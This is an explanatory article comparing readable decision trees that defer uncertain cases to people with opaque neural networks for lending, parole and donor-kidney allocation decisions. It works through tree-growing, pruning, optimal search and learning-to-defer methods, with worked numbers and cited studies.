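# Readable decision trees with human escalation compared with opaque neural networks for decisions about individuals

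## What are the two designs, and why do people argue about them?

Lenders, hospitals, courts and welfare agencies use statistical models to make, or help make, decisions about individual people. A consequential decision is one that can seriously affect a person's money, health, liberty, work or benefits. The models learn from past cases, often stored as tabular data, with a row for each person and named columns for facts such as income, age and payment history. There are two competing designs. In one, a short set of readable rules is used to decide the clear cases, and a person decides the rest. In the other, a neural network scores every case using many layers of learned numerical weights, and nobody can follow the calculation from start to finish.

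An invented loan applicant shows the difference. She is a nurse who arrived from abroad eight months ago. She has a permanent contract, has never missed a payment, and wants a loan whose repayments would take a fifth of her income. The first lender uses a decision tree, a sequence of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision:

1. Has the applicant missed a payment in the past year? If yes, refuse. If no, go to question 2.
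2. Would the repayments take more than 35% of the applicant's income? If yes, refuse. If no, go to question 3.
3. Does the applicant's credit record go back at least two years? If yes, approve. If no, send to an officer.

The tree has four end points, or leaves. Everyone who gives the same sequence of answers lands on the same leaf and gets the same decision. The nurse lands on "send to an officer". The officer can ask for her contract and her credit record from her old country, neither of which is in the lender's data. Researchers call it deferral when a model passes a case to a person or another model instead of deciding it. Escalation is deferral to a person with the authority to decide. If 12 of every 100 applicants reach the nurse's leaf, the deferral rate is 12%.

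This tree is a readable model (researchers say "interpretable"), small and plain enough for a person to follow from input to output. The nurse can see that the third question stopped her and that a wrong date in her credit file would matter.

The second lender feeds 150 columns of data into a neural network, which returns 0.31, an estimated 31% chance that the nurse will default. The lender refuses everyone above 0.25, so it refuses her. The network is an opaque model, or black box, which means people cannot follow how it works, in this case because it is too complex. The nurse is probably an outlier, a case unlike those the model learned from, because the lender's records include few recent arrivals. The score does not show this. If she asks for a reason, the lender can run a second method over the network's output and give her an after-the-fact explanation, perhaps "short credit history",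 but she cannot recompute the score to check whether the explanation is right.

### Readability and escalation

This version of the comparison is lopsided because the first lender has two good features and the second has neither. Either lender could change one feature without changing the other.

| | An officer decides the uncertain cases | The model decides every case |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable model** | The three-question tree as it stands | The same tree, with "send to an officer" changed to "refuse" |
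| **Opaque model** | The network, with scores from 0.20 to 0.35 going to an officer | The network, with a single cut-off at 0.25 |

A person hears the nurse's case in both cells of the left-hand column. In the top right cell, she can fully understand the refusal but can't do anything about it.

Louisiana's parole system is a real example of a missing escalation route. ProPublica reported that a state law gives much of the parole board's power to a risk-scoring tool called TIGER, which keeps thousands of prisoners from early release and relies on factors they cannot change. The story, also carried by the New Orleans radio station WWNO (2025), quotes Pearl Wise, who sat on the board until 2023 and thinks prisoners deserve the chance to show they have changed. Publishing the tool's formula would not give them that chance, because they would still have no one with the power to hear them.

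Trees can also defer cases to an opaque model instead of a person. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (2026) describes a sequence of small trees that decide the cases where a simple model is accurate and pass on the rest. People with the hardest cases therefore get decisions that are harder to read than everyone else's.

### Rudin's argument

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, made the most influential case for readable models. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Her argument is about readability, so escalation to a human needs a separate defence.

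Rudin first argues that a readable model need not predict less well on structured data, meaning tables whose columns measure something meaningful. Many researchers assume otherwise, which she calls a myth. She says that on such data, neural networks and boosted trees (sums of hundreds of small trees, accurate on tables but opaque as a whole) often do no better than much simpler models. Her reason is that many different models usually fit a limited dataset about equally well, and if that collection of good models is large, it probably includes a simple one.

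Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, narrowed the claim to noisy problems, in which identical inputs can lead to different outcomes. For example, two borrowers with identical data may have different outcomes because one falls ill, and a more complex model cannot recover information missing from the data. Rudin grants that neural networks dominate tasks such as labelling photographs, where a picture of a chair always contains a chair. She reasons that a good simple model probably exists for noisy problems, which gives grounds to look for one but does not guarantee that one exists for a given lender's data. She also concedes that the search can be computationally hard and take expert time.

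Rudin next criticizes after-the-fact explanations. If an explanation matched the network on every case, the lender could use it instead of the network. Otherwise it is wrong in some cases, and the applicant cannot tell whether hers is one of them. Even an explanation that reproduces the network's outputs may give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in her data, so an explanation method could mimic the model fairly well with a rule about race, which the model never uses. She also doubts explanations of the form "with $5,000 less debt you would have qualified", because another change, such as a better-paid job, might have had the same effect, and the lender does not know which change this applicant could manage.

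A readable model is also easier to check, both for the people who use it and for those it concerns. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts and parole boards use to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. It draws on more than 130 factors, many of which staff enter by hand. If they get one entry in a hundred wrong, at random, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>, or about 73%, compared with about 3% for a tree with three questions. However, a single error in a short tree is more likely to change the decision, because each answer has more influence. People who can read a model can also see what it leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. Seeing what is left out also helps with escalation, because an officer who can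 read the tree knows why the nurse's file has arrived and which facts nobody has yet considered.

Rudin would put the burden of proof on the sellers of opaque models. She suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version of the rule would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how well readable methods perform.

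### The parole case

Rudin cites the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner, to show the harm that a secret score can do, and treats it as an example of typographical error. The fullest account, the lawyer Rebecca Wexler's *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), describes something other than a typographical error.

Rodríguez had served 26 years for taking part, at sixteen, in an armed robbery that left a man dead. In July 2016 the parole board turned him down, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct, although he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. The evaluator who filled in the form had answered "yes" to question 19, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?", when the answer should have been "no". The question calls for an opinion, and the error was a misjudgement rather than a typo. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism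 prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reports that Rodríguez noticed the error only after he was denied parole.

Northpointe, the company that sells COMPAS, treats the weight of each answer as a trade secret, so Rodríguez could not calculate how much the mistake had affected his score. He compared forms with other prisoners instead. One man's score had dropped from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale when a reassessment changed that single answer. In September 2016 a member of the prison staff agreed in writing that Rodríguez's answer should change, but nobody changed it. He went back to the board in January 2017 with the same score, and this time the board granted him parole.

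Rudin cites Wexler's shorter piece, the New York Times article *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), which differs from the longer version on one point. In the shorter piece, Rodríguez could neither explain the effect of the error nor persuade anyone to correct it. In the longer version he did both, but still no one corrected it.

The case is good evidence against secrecy. If Rodríguez had known the weights, he could have shown the effect of question 19 without finding a prisoner whose form happened to match his. The case is much weaker evidence against neural networks, because COMPAS is not one, and Rudin herself thinks its documentation describes a model people could read if the company published it. Readable models can also receive bad data. Rudin and colleagues recount a Californian case in which someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a very simple, transparent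 score, and the defendant went free before trial and murdered a bystander. People made the final decision about Rodríguez on both occasions, and they reached opposite results although they saw the same wrong number.

### The case for neural networks

The older view among statisticians was that more accurate models are harder to interpret. Leo Breiman, who helped invent the standard method for growing decision trees, wrote in 2001 that simple functions do not make the most accurate predictors, and he gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin answers that Breiman was grading a 1984 algorithm and that modern ones find better trees. If Breiman was even partly right, readable trees also harm some people, because they refuse applicants whom a more accurate model would have approved.

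The disagreement is sharpest in medicine. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes a "Validation View", which holds that a tool may need no explanation if clinical testing has shown it to be accurate and reliable. Supporters point to drugs that doctors prescribe without knowing how they work. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* replies that only specialists may operate some medical tools, such as radiography machines, because users have to understand how the device can fail. The reply has some force, but it shows only that users need to know about failures, and they might learn that from thorough testing without a readable model.

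Neural networks can also take in documents, such as the nurse's contract, and images, such as a scan for cancer. A tree can't use either until a person or another model turns it into columns, and any information lost in that step can't inform the decision. Rudin's answer is to build networks that show part of their working, for instance by comparing regions of a new image with typical regions from the training images. This makes decisions about images somewhat readable, though not as easy to follow as a tree with three questions.

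A neural network can also escalate cases to an officer (the bottom left cell of the table), and a lender who cares most about the nurse getting a hearing could choose that design.

The last objection concerns the officer. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes the researcher Ben Green, who calls it "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. People show automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it, and *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites research in which this happens even when the person keeps formal authority. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations, where a safeguard ought to work best. These findings concern people who check a recommendation,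 whereas the tree gives the officer only a file, so automation bias is less of a risk. But the officer then decides alone on the cases where past records helped least, and may do no better than guessing.

Much of this quarrel is about facts. The case for the readable tree with an officer behind it rests on these claims:

- On tabular data, a model small enough to read predicts about as well as the best opaque one.
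- The tree hands over the people it would have misjudged, and seldom misjudges those it keeps.
- Officers decide the escalated cases better than a model would.
- People who can read a model catch errors that they would miss in a neural network with an explanation attached.
- A neural network is worse than a tree at picking out its own uncertain cases. If it is just as good, escalation gives no reason to prefer the tree.
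- Institutions correct the errors that readers find, as the New York prison failed to do for Rodríguez.

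## How does a tree learn its rules and decide when to hand a case over?

A lender could write the questions in its tree by hand, but more often a program derives them from past cases. Suppose the lender has records of 600 borrowers, of whom 234 (39%) defaulted. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses only two facts about each borrower: whether they had missed a payment in the year before the loan, and whether their credit record went back at least two years. The program then produces a smaller version of the tree that sent the nurse to an officer.

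### Growing and pruning a tree

The program starts with all 600 borrowers in one group and looks for the question that best separates those who defaulted from those who repaid. A yes-or-no column allows only one question. For a numeric column such as income, the program tries many thresholds, each of which is a candidate split.

To compare candidates, the program needs a measure of how mixed a group is, which researchers call its impurity. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the manual page of a free machine-learning library, gives two common measures. If a share p of the group defaulted, they are:

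- Gini impurity = 2p(1 − p)
- Entropy = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Both measures are zero when everyone in the group had the same outcome and highest when the group is half and half. Gini impurity is also the chance that two random draws from the group have different outcomes. The impurity of a split is the average impurity of the two new groups, weighted by their size.

All 600 borrowers together have a Gini impurity of 2 × 0.39 × 0.61 = 0.476. The two candidate questions divide them as follows:

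| Question | Answer | Borrowers | Defaulted | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment? | Yes | 200 | 170 (85%) | 0.255 |
| | No | 400 | 64 (16%) | 0.269 |
| Record of two years or more? | Yes | 300 | 90 (30%) | 0.420 |
| | No | 300 | 144 (48%) | 0.499 |

The weighted average for missed payments is (200 × 0.255 + 400 × 0.269) / 600 = 0.264. For the credit record it is 0.460, so the program uses missed payments for the first split.

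The program then repeats the search inside each new group. Among the 400 borrowers with no missed payment, the credit-record question separates 200 with long records, of whom 4 defaulted, from 200 with short records, of whom 60 defaulted. The average impurity falls from 0.269 to 0.230. Among the 200 who had missed a payment, the same question barely lowers the impurity, so the program stops. The tree now has three leaves, and each gets the decision that suits most of its borrowers: approve for the two groups with no missed payment, and refuse for the group that had missed one.

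This method is called greedy because it takes the best split at each step and never revises earlier ones. It is fast, but it can fail when two facts matter only in combination, since neither question looks useful alone. The scikit-learn documentation also warns that small changes in the data can produce a completely different tree. The nurse could therefore get different reasons from this year's tree and next year's, even if the lender's records had barely changed.

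A program that never stops splitting ends up with leaves of one or two borrowers, which reflect chance patterns in the data. Pruning removes such branches. The usual method gives each tree a score, R + α × (number of leaves), where R measures how badly the tree fits the data and α is a penalty per leaf that the lender chooses. The program cuts branches that reduce R by less than the penalty for their extra leaves.

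The choice of R can determine whether pruning keeps the credit-record question. Without the question, the tree approves all 400 borrowers who had missed no payment and makes 64 errors. With it, the tree approves both groups of 200 and makes 4 + 60 = 64 errors. If R counts errors, the question doesn't reduce R, so any penalty above zero removes it. scikit-learn uses impurity for R instead, and the question then stays for any α below 0.026. The question doesn't help a tree that must decide every case, but a tree that can defer needs it to separate borrowers who nearly always repay from those who are hard to predict.

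### Searching for the best small tree

Instead of growing a tree greedily, a program can search for the best one. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, look for the tree that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves.

With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf improves the score only if it corrects more than 1% of cases, which is 6 of the 600 borrowers. Pruning uses a score of the same form, but it only trims a tree that a greedy program has already grown, whereas this search covers every possible tree.

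Hu and colleagues count 1,000 possible trees for ten yes-or-no columns and a depth of up to two questions, about 5 million for up to three, and about 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> for up to four. Real data soon has hundreds of such columns, because a column such as income becomes many yes-or-no columns, one for each threshold. Finding the best tree is NP-hard, which means that no known method runs in a manageable time on every large dataset.

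Programs shorten the search with branch and bound, which rules out whole families of trees at once. Suppose the best tree so far scores 0.19, and the finished leaves of a partly built tree already misclassify 17% of all cases. The penalty of 0.01 for each of its three leaves brings its score to at least 0.20 however it is completed, so the program drops it and all its extensions. Programs also store solutions for reuse. The borrowers with short records and no missed payments are the same 200 people whichever question comes first, so the program needs to find the best subtree for them only once.

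*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024), the largest comparison of greedy and optimal trees, found that optimal trees were on average both smaller and more accurate across 109 real datasets. More data did not close the gap. Greedy trees with no depth limit could match or beat the optimal ones for accuracy, but they stayed larger, which makes them harder to read. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) puts the average difference in accuracy at one to two percentage points, citing earlier work, with gaps of up to ten points on some datasets.

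Most of that gain comes from the first few questions. Babbar and colleagues search thoroughly near the top of the tree and greedily near the leaves, which makes their program more than 100 times faster than exact search with almost no loss of accuracy. In *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, Tu and Fan (2026) merge the records of people with identical answers into one weighted record and report speedups of up to 121 times. Exact search over all columns still runs out of time or memory on deeper trees.

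But an optimal tree can still lead to poor decisions if its objective is poorly chosen. On the lender's data, the tree with the best score contains only the question about missed payments, because the credit-record question corrects no errors and adds a leaf, which the objective penalizes. Using that tree, the lender would approve the nurse along with everyone else who had missed no payments. The tree has no separate leaf for people like her, so the lender can't use it to send their cases to an officer.

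### When is a case worth handing over?

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject a case instead of classifying it. Suppose an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of c. If the most likely outcome has probability q, choosing it is wrong with probability 1 − q, so the expected penalty is 1 − q. The system should therefore reject the case when 1 − q is greater than c.

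With two possible outcomes, this means rejecting every case whose probability of default lies between c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system decides only if the probability is below 20% or above 80%. The estimates need to be accurate only near these two thresholds, because the system makes the same decision at 88% as at 96%. If c is 0.5 or more, the system never rejects a case, because predicting the more likely of two outcomes is wrong at most half the time.

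Chow's c is a fixed cost, whatever happens to the case afterwards. An officer who reviews loan files makes mistakes too, so the lender has to count two things: the officer's errors and the price of the officer's time. Let e be the error rate of a leaf, h the officer's error rate on the same people, and r the price of a review, measured in errors. Deciding by tree costs e per person and escalating costs h + r. The lender should escalate the leaf when

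e > h + r.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this rule, in which the system defers to the expert when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the penalty for deferring. Without the expert's expected loss, this becomes Chow's rule.

Suppose a review costs 0.10 and the officer is wrong in 8% of cases. The threshold is then 18%. If 600 new applicants resemble the past borrowers, the costs are:

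| Leaf (200 applicants each) | Tree's decision | Errors | Error rate | Cost if the tree decides | Cost if the officer decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, long record | Approve | 4 | 2% | 4 | 36 |
| No missed payment, short record | Approve | 60 | 30% | 60 | 36 |
| Missed payment | Refuse | 30 | 15% | 30 | 36 |

The lender escalates only the applicants with short records, which lowers the total cost from 94 to 70, or from 0.157 to 0.117 per applicant. Errors fall further, from 94 to 50, but the lender pays for 200 reviews. The one-question tree would escalate nobody, because its two leaves have error rates of 16% and 15%, both under the threshold, so its cost would stay at 0.157 per applicant.

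The rule leaves 30 people wrongly refused because they had missed a payment, though they would have repaid the loan. An officer would cut the errors in that leaf from 30 to 16, but the 200 reviews would cost as much as 20 errors. This result depends on the cost the lender assigns to an error. If an error costs k instead of 1, the threshold becomes h + r/k. At k = 2 it drops to 13%, and the lender should escalate the missed-payment leaf as well. After a wrong refusal, the lender may lose a little interest and the applicant a home, so the two would probably choose different values of k.

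The result also depends on the officer's error rate. The 8% may be an average over all files, and people with short records are probably harder to judge than most. If the officer is wrong about more than 20% of them, escalating that leaf is worse than letting the tree decide. The leaf's own error rate is also an estimate, and an unreliable one when the leaf holds few cases.

### Training the model and the hand-over rule together

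So far the lender has grown a tree first and chosen the leaves to escalate afterwards. Learning-to-defer methods can instead train the model and the hand-over rule together. The program minimises the average loss across cases. The loss for each case is the model's error if the model decides, or the expert's error plus a penalty for asking if the model defers.

Joint training can help because a small model cannot fit every case well. If an officer will review every applicant with a short credit record, the tree can use its few questions on the others. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) call joint training the single-stage version. In their two-stage version, the model is already fixed and the program learns only whom to ask about each case. This suits large models that are too expensive to retrain.

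Training a neural network this way is difficult because the usual method makes many small adjustments, and a count of errors changes in jumps, so it doesn't show which adjustments would help. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mao and colleagues work on proving that a low surrogate loss also means a low true loss. Programs that search for optimal trees can avoid the problem because they count errors directly.

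When there is no penalty for asking the expert, the best rule is for the model to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right, according to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026). An expert who sees information missing from the model's data, such as the nurse's contract, could do better than even the best possible model of that data.

A tree with deferring leaves is a readable model with a readable hand-over rule, although learning to defer requires neither. Two methods from 2026 train such trees, but both send the difficult cases to an opaque model.

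### Relabelling the leaves of an ordinary tree

Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, allow each leaf one of three labels: yes, no or defer. Their simplest method grows an ordinary greedy tree and then relabels its leaves. For each leaf, the program counts the errors that the majority decision makes on the training cases. It also counts the opaque model's errors on the same cases and adds a penalty for each deferred case. If the second total is lower, it labels the leaf "defer". With an opaque model that errs in 8% of cases and a penalty of 0.10, the program defers a leaf when the majority decision is wrong in more than 18% of its cases, which is the same threshold as the lender's. Here the penalty represents the loss of readability, since the opaque model costs almost nothing to run.

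An organisation may prefer to cap the share of cases handed to a person, for example at a fifth, rather than set a penalty for each handover. Choosing which leaves to hand over is then a knapsack problem, which means selecting the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each leaf is an item, its weight is its share of the cases, and its value is the number of errors that handing it over would avoid. Knapsack problems are hard in general, but a readable tree has so few leaves that standard programs can solve this one exactly.

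A cap on deferred cases can lead to a choice that no fixed penalty per deferred case would produce. Suppose the cap is 200 cases. Deferring a leaf of 250 people would avoid 60 errors, or 0.24 per person, and deferring a leaf of 200 people would avoid 44, or 0.22 per person. Any penalty low enough to defer the leaf of 200 also defers the leaf of 250, which exceeds the cap. The knapsack program defers only the leaf of 200. Schwartz and colleagues constructed data on which relying on a penalty adds almost 25 percentage points of error, but on real datasets they found a difference of less than 0.3 points.

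Relabelling seems crude because the greedy program grows the tree without considering deferral, so the researchers built two more sophisticated methods. One changes the impurity measure to favour splits that separate cases where the opaque model is informative from cases where it is not. The other uses an exact search to find the best tree, and scores each possible leaf by the loss from deciding or deferring, whichever is lower.

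The extra work improved accuracy only slightly. Each method's score was its accuracy averaged over every possible split of the work between the tree and the opaque model. On 15 real datasets, simple relabelling averaged 84.8 or 84.9, depending on the impurity measure, and the other two methods each averaged about 85.4. The methods differed by up to 10.9 points on some small datasets, but none was consistently best.

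The 15 datasets come from an original set of 20. Exact search ran out of memory on two. The researchers also left out the MONK problems, three artificial puzzles in which no single column is informative by itself. Exact search did better on those, as they expected. Because exact search needs yes-or-no columns, they reduced numerical columns to "above or below the median". A lender whose tree can use income thresholds other than the median might see larger differences.

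Schwartz and colleagues also have a theoretical explanation. Suppose the opaque model is equally accurate everywhere, and the greedy tree is as good as any tree that never defers. If that tree's error rate is R, relabelling trails the best possible method by at most R(1 − 2R), ignoring sampling error. This limit is 8 percentage points when R is 10%, and it peaks at 12.5 points when R is 25%. These are large margins for a lender, so the experiments are better evidence for relabelling than the theorem is. The guarantee also weakens, and can become meaningless, when the opaque model is much better on some cases than on others. Both of the more sophisticated methods beat relabelling on an artificial dataset that the researchers built to have this property.

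### Passing the hard cases to a second tree

*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, by Heile, McTavish, Seltzer and Rudin, proposes passing deferred cases through a sequence of small trees so that readable models can decide more of them. Each tree is trained to minimise a weighted sum of its errors, deferrals and splits. An opaque model, such as the boosted-tree program XGBoost, decides the cases that the last tree defers.

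If the first tree is already optimal, adding a branch to replace a deferral raises the penalty for splits by more than it lowers the tree's other penalties. A second tree takes the cases from all the deferring leaves together, so one question can apply to people from several of them. The program can also lower the penalty for splits as the remaining group shrinks.

Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The program trains an opaque model on all the cases, which start with equal weight.
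2. It trains a tree that can either decide a case or defer to that opaque model.
3. It checks which cases the sequence of trees still defers. If there are none, or no fewer than before, it stops.
4. It gives full weight to the deferred cases and less to the others, depending on how far they are from the deferred group. Then it starts the next round, with a new opaque model and a new tree.

The weights in step 4 guard against errors caused by memorisation. An opaque model can partly memorise its training cases, and the trees can't match its apparent accuracy on the ones it has memorised. The trees then defer those cases, and the opaque model does badly on new people of the same kind. The researchers found that its error rate on deferred cases could be more than ten times the tree's error rate on the cases the tree kept. Training only on the deferred cases would leave the next models with even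 less data, so the program also learns from similar cases that earlier trees have already decided. The weights make a case that almost landed on a deferring leaf count for more than one far from it.

In an example that predicts demand for rental bikes, two trees with a total of 13 deciding leaves handle most cases, and the rest go to XGBoost. Across the datasets in the study, these sequences of trees usually come close to XGBoost's accuracy while deferring no more than a quarter of cases to it. However, they can give the reader a longer path to follow, because someone whose case reaches the second tree has to follow both.

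### What changes when a person takes the opaque model's place

A lender can't simply send the cases in a tree's deferring leaves to a loan officer, because the program chose those leaves where the opaque model did better than the tree, and the officer's strengths may lie elsewhere. Suppose XGBoost is wrong about 28% of applicants with short credit records, because the columns contain little that would help any model. With a deferral penalty of 0.10, deferring them gives an expected loss of 0.28 + 0.10 = 0.38 per person, more than the tree's 0.30, so the program keeps the leaf and approves everyone in it. An officer who can read employment contracts and foreign credit records might be wrong about only 8%. Conversely, XGBoost may do well on cases that depend on a complicated interaction among ten columns, which an officer would be unlikely to spot.

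The lender therefore has to train the tree on the officer's record, which is much harder to get than an opaque model's answers. The model can answer every past case in seconds, but officers have usually seen only some of the files, and nobody knows whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) mentions recent work on missing expert judgements and on dividing cases among experts with limited time.

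Simple relabelling is the easiest of these methods to adapt. The lender can grow the tree without the officer, then have the officer judge a sample of files from each finished leaf to get one error rate per leaf. The other methods compare a huge number of possible leaves during training, so they need the officer's answer on every case or a good estimate of it. The sequence of trees also retrains its opaque model in every round to specialise in the remaining cases, which a lender can't do with its officers. But the guarantee for relabelling assumes a reviewer who is about equally good at everything, and an officer with access to extra documents will be much better on some files than on others.

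The price of a deferral also means something different when the case goes to an officer. It covers salaries and the applicant's wait, and it may rise with the number of cases. An officer with too many files may start to rush, while an opaque model's accuracy doesn't depend on how many cases it has handled that day. The rule e > h + r treats h as fixed. If h rises with the workload, each leaf that the lender escalates makes the others less worth escalating, so the lender has to choose the leaves together, under a cap on the number of files an officer can read properly.

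## How does this work on a real decision? Allocating donor kidneys

When an American donates a kidney after death, a computer ranks the compatible patients under national priority rules. The local organ procurement organisation offers the kidney down this list, and each patient's transplant centre accepts or refuses it. More than 90,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney, according to UNOS's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip*. Yet nearly 30% of the kidneys that surgeons recover never reach a patient, although many would have worked. A kidney deteriorates outside the body, so after enough refusals there is too little time left to find a centre that will accept it.

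The organisation can instead go out of sequence, leaving the list to offer the kidney to a centre that is likely to use it. This may save the kidney, but it bypasses the patients higher up. In one case from a New York Times investigation (also carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2025), a patient was skipped and the kidney went to a man 3,557 places further down.

Staff now make this choice often and with little guidance. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) found that 22.6% of kidney transplants from deceased donors in 2024 were out of sequence. The median position at which organisations first left the list had fallen from 466 in 2020 to 29. The paper also examined donors who had one kidney allocated in sequence and the other out of sequence, and neither the organ's quality nor timing seemed to explain the difference. The out-of-sequence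 recipients had spent less time on dialysis (a median of 2.7 years, against 4.7) and were more likely to have private insurance.

Nobody knows how many kidneys the practice saves. In *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the allocation rules, reports that more organs went unused as the practice spread. Harder-to-place organs could explain both trends. The practice has declined since 2025 under closer oversight, according to OPTN (2026). Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) reports that fewer kidneys went unused in 2025, but there were also fewer donors that year.

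*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of readable rules for identifying the kidneys that should leave the list. The system defers when there is too little evidence for its rules.

### What the system predicts

The system estimates the chance that a centre will accept a kidney for a patient at position 100 or earlier on the list, called an early match below. About 90% of the kidneys that were eventually accepted had an early match. A kidney still unplaced after position 100 had a 58% chance of being discarded, compared with 20% at the start of the list. However, about a fifth of the kidneys without an early match went to someone further down.

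The researchers used records of 143,821 kidneys from 2016 to 2019 and from 2023 to June 2025, leaving out the years that the pandemic disrupted. They divided the donors at random, keeping both kidneys from a donor together:

- 100,674 kidneys (70%) to train the models
- 21,573 kidneys (15%) to measure how reliable each rule is
- 21,574 kidneys (15%) for the final test

The second group is needed because a program picks rules that fit its training data, so they look better there than they are.

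Some of the labels may be wrong. For 23% of donors, the records show one early acceptance but not which of the two kidneys it was for. If surgeons transplanted both, the researchers counted both as early matches, although the second may have gone to someone far down the list.

The researchers also excluded 16,056 kidneys whose donors had an out-of-sequence code in their records, since those cases don't show whether the list would have worked. This probably excluded many of the kidneys that staff considered hard to place, which the system is meant to find. The filter also missed some out-of-sequence cases because it didn't cover the code "other, specify", under which Yu and colleagues found more than a million out-of-sequence offers.

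### Two costs and a threshold

Keeping a kidney on the list costs 1 if it doesn't get an early match, because it may go to waste. Sending it out of sequence costs β if the list would have matched it early, because patients lose their turn for nothing. If p is the probability of an early match, the expected costs are:

- keep the kidney on the list: 1 − p
- send it out of sequence: βp

These are equal when p = 1/(1 + β). The system keeps kidneys with p above this threshold on the list and sends those below it out of sequence.

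Pollack and colleagues mainly use β = 0.5, which makes a missed early match twice as bad as a needless bypass and puts the threshold at 2/3. A kidney with a 60% chance of an early match leaves the list, because the expected loss is 0.30 if it leaves and 0.40 if it stays. At β = 2 the threshold would be 1/3 and the same kidney would stay. Choosing β is a judgement about fairness and waste that can't be settled with the data. The researchers suggest consulting clinicians and procurement staff about it in future work.

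### When is a rule certain enough to decide?

The first of the two readable models is an ordinary greedy decision tree. Each leaf has an early-match rate, measured on the second group of kidneys, but a rate based on a few kidneys could be far from the true one. The researchers therefore calculate a confidence interval, a range of values for the true rate that is consistent with the data. They use the 99% Wilson interval. If a share p̂ of the n kidneys in a leaf matched early, its limits are

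[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 2.576.

The tree decides only if the whole interval is on one side of the threshold. Two invented leaves with the same rate show the effect of size when the threshold is 2/3:

| Early matches | Rate | 99% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 360 | 83% | 0.78 to 0.88 | Keep on the list |
| 20 of 24 | 83% | 0.57 to 0.95 | Abstain |

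A leaf with this rate needs about 54 kidneys before the tree can decide. A leaf with a rate of 70%, much closer to the threshold, would need more than 1,300.

The lender's rule in the previous section compared the tree's errors with the officer's, but the Wilson test shows only whether there is enough data to tell which action is better on average. A leaf can therefore pass the test and still be wrong about many kidneys. One real leaf covers kidneys with fairly poor scores on the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI), a scale from 0% to 100% on which higher is worse. Its interval runs from 0.499 to 0.663, just below 2/3, so the tree sends all of them out of sequence, although half or more would probably have matched early. More data would narrow the intervals until the tree could decide at nearly every leaf, but it wouldn't make the outcome for a single kidney easier to predict.

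The second model starts from a random forest, which averages many trees grown on random parts of the data and has too many leaves to read. A program called FIRE picked 80 leaves from nine of the trees, and each leaf became a separate rule with its own Wilson interval. When a kidney matches several rules, the model uses the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit among them, so it decides only if every matching rule supports the same action. It abstains if no rule matches.

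The system combines the two models as follows:

- If both decide and agree, it takes that action.
- If one decides and the other abstains, it follows the one that decides.
- If both abstain, or they contradict each other, it defers.

For example, it defers kidneys that have a good KDPI and fairly low creatinine (a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood) but noticeable scarring. The tree's interval for them is 0.486 to 0.710, which includes 2/3, and none of the 80 rules covers them.

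To check the decision about a single kidney, someone follows one path through the tree and perhaps four or five extra rules, which is manageable. But few people could keep the whole system in their heads, because it has more than 60 leaves that give a decision and 80 further rules.

### What the test found

The rules made the decision for 93.5% of the test kidneys, and the system deferred the other 6.5%. The study had no human reviewers, so XGBoost made the deferred decisions instead.

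Taken separately, the tree was right about 78.8% of all test kidneys, the full random forest about 80.1% and XGBoost about 81.5%. A rule based on KDPI alone managed 73.9%. The combined system reached 80.2%, including XGBoost's decisions on the deferred kidneys, but its accuracy depended heavily on whether the two readable models agreed:

| How the system handled the kidney | Share of kidneys | Accuracy of the rules | Accuracy of XGBoost |
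|---|---|---|---|
| Both models decided and agreed | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Only the tree decided | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Only the rule set decided | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Deferred | 6.5% | None | 70.4% |

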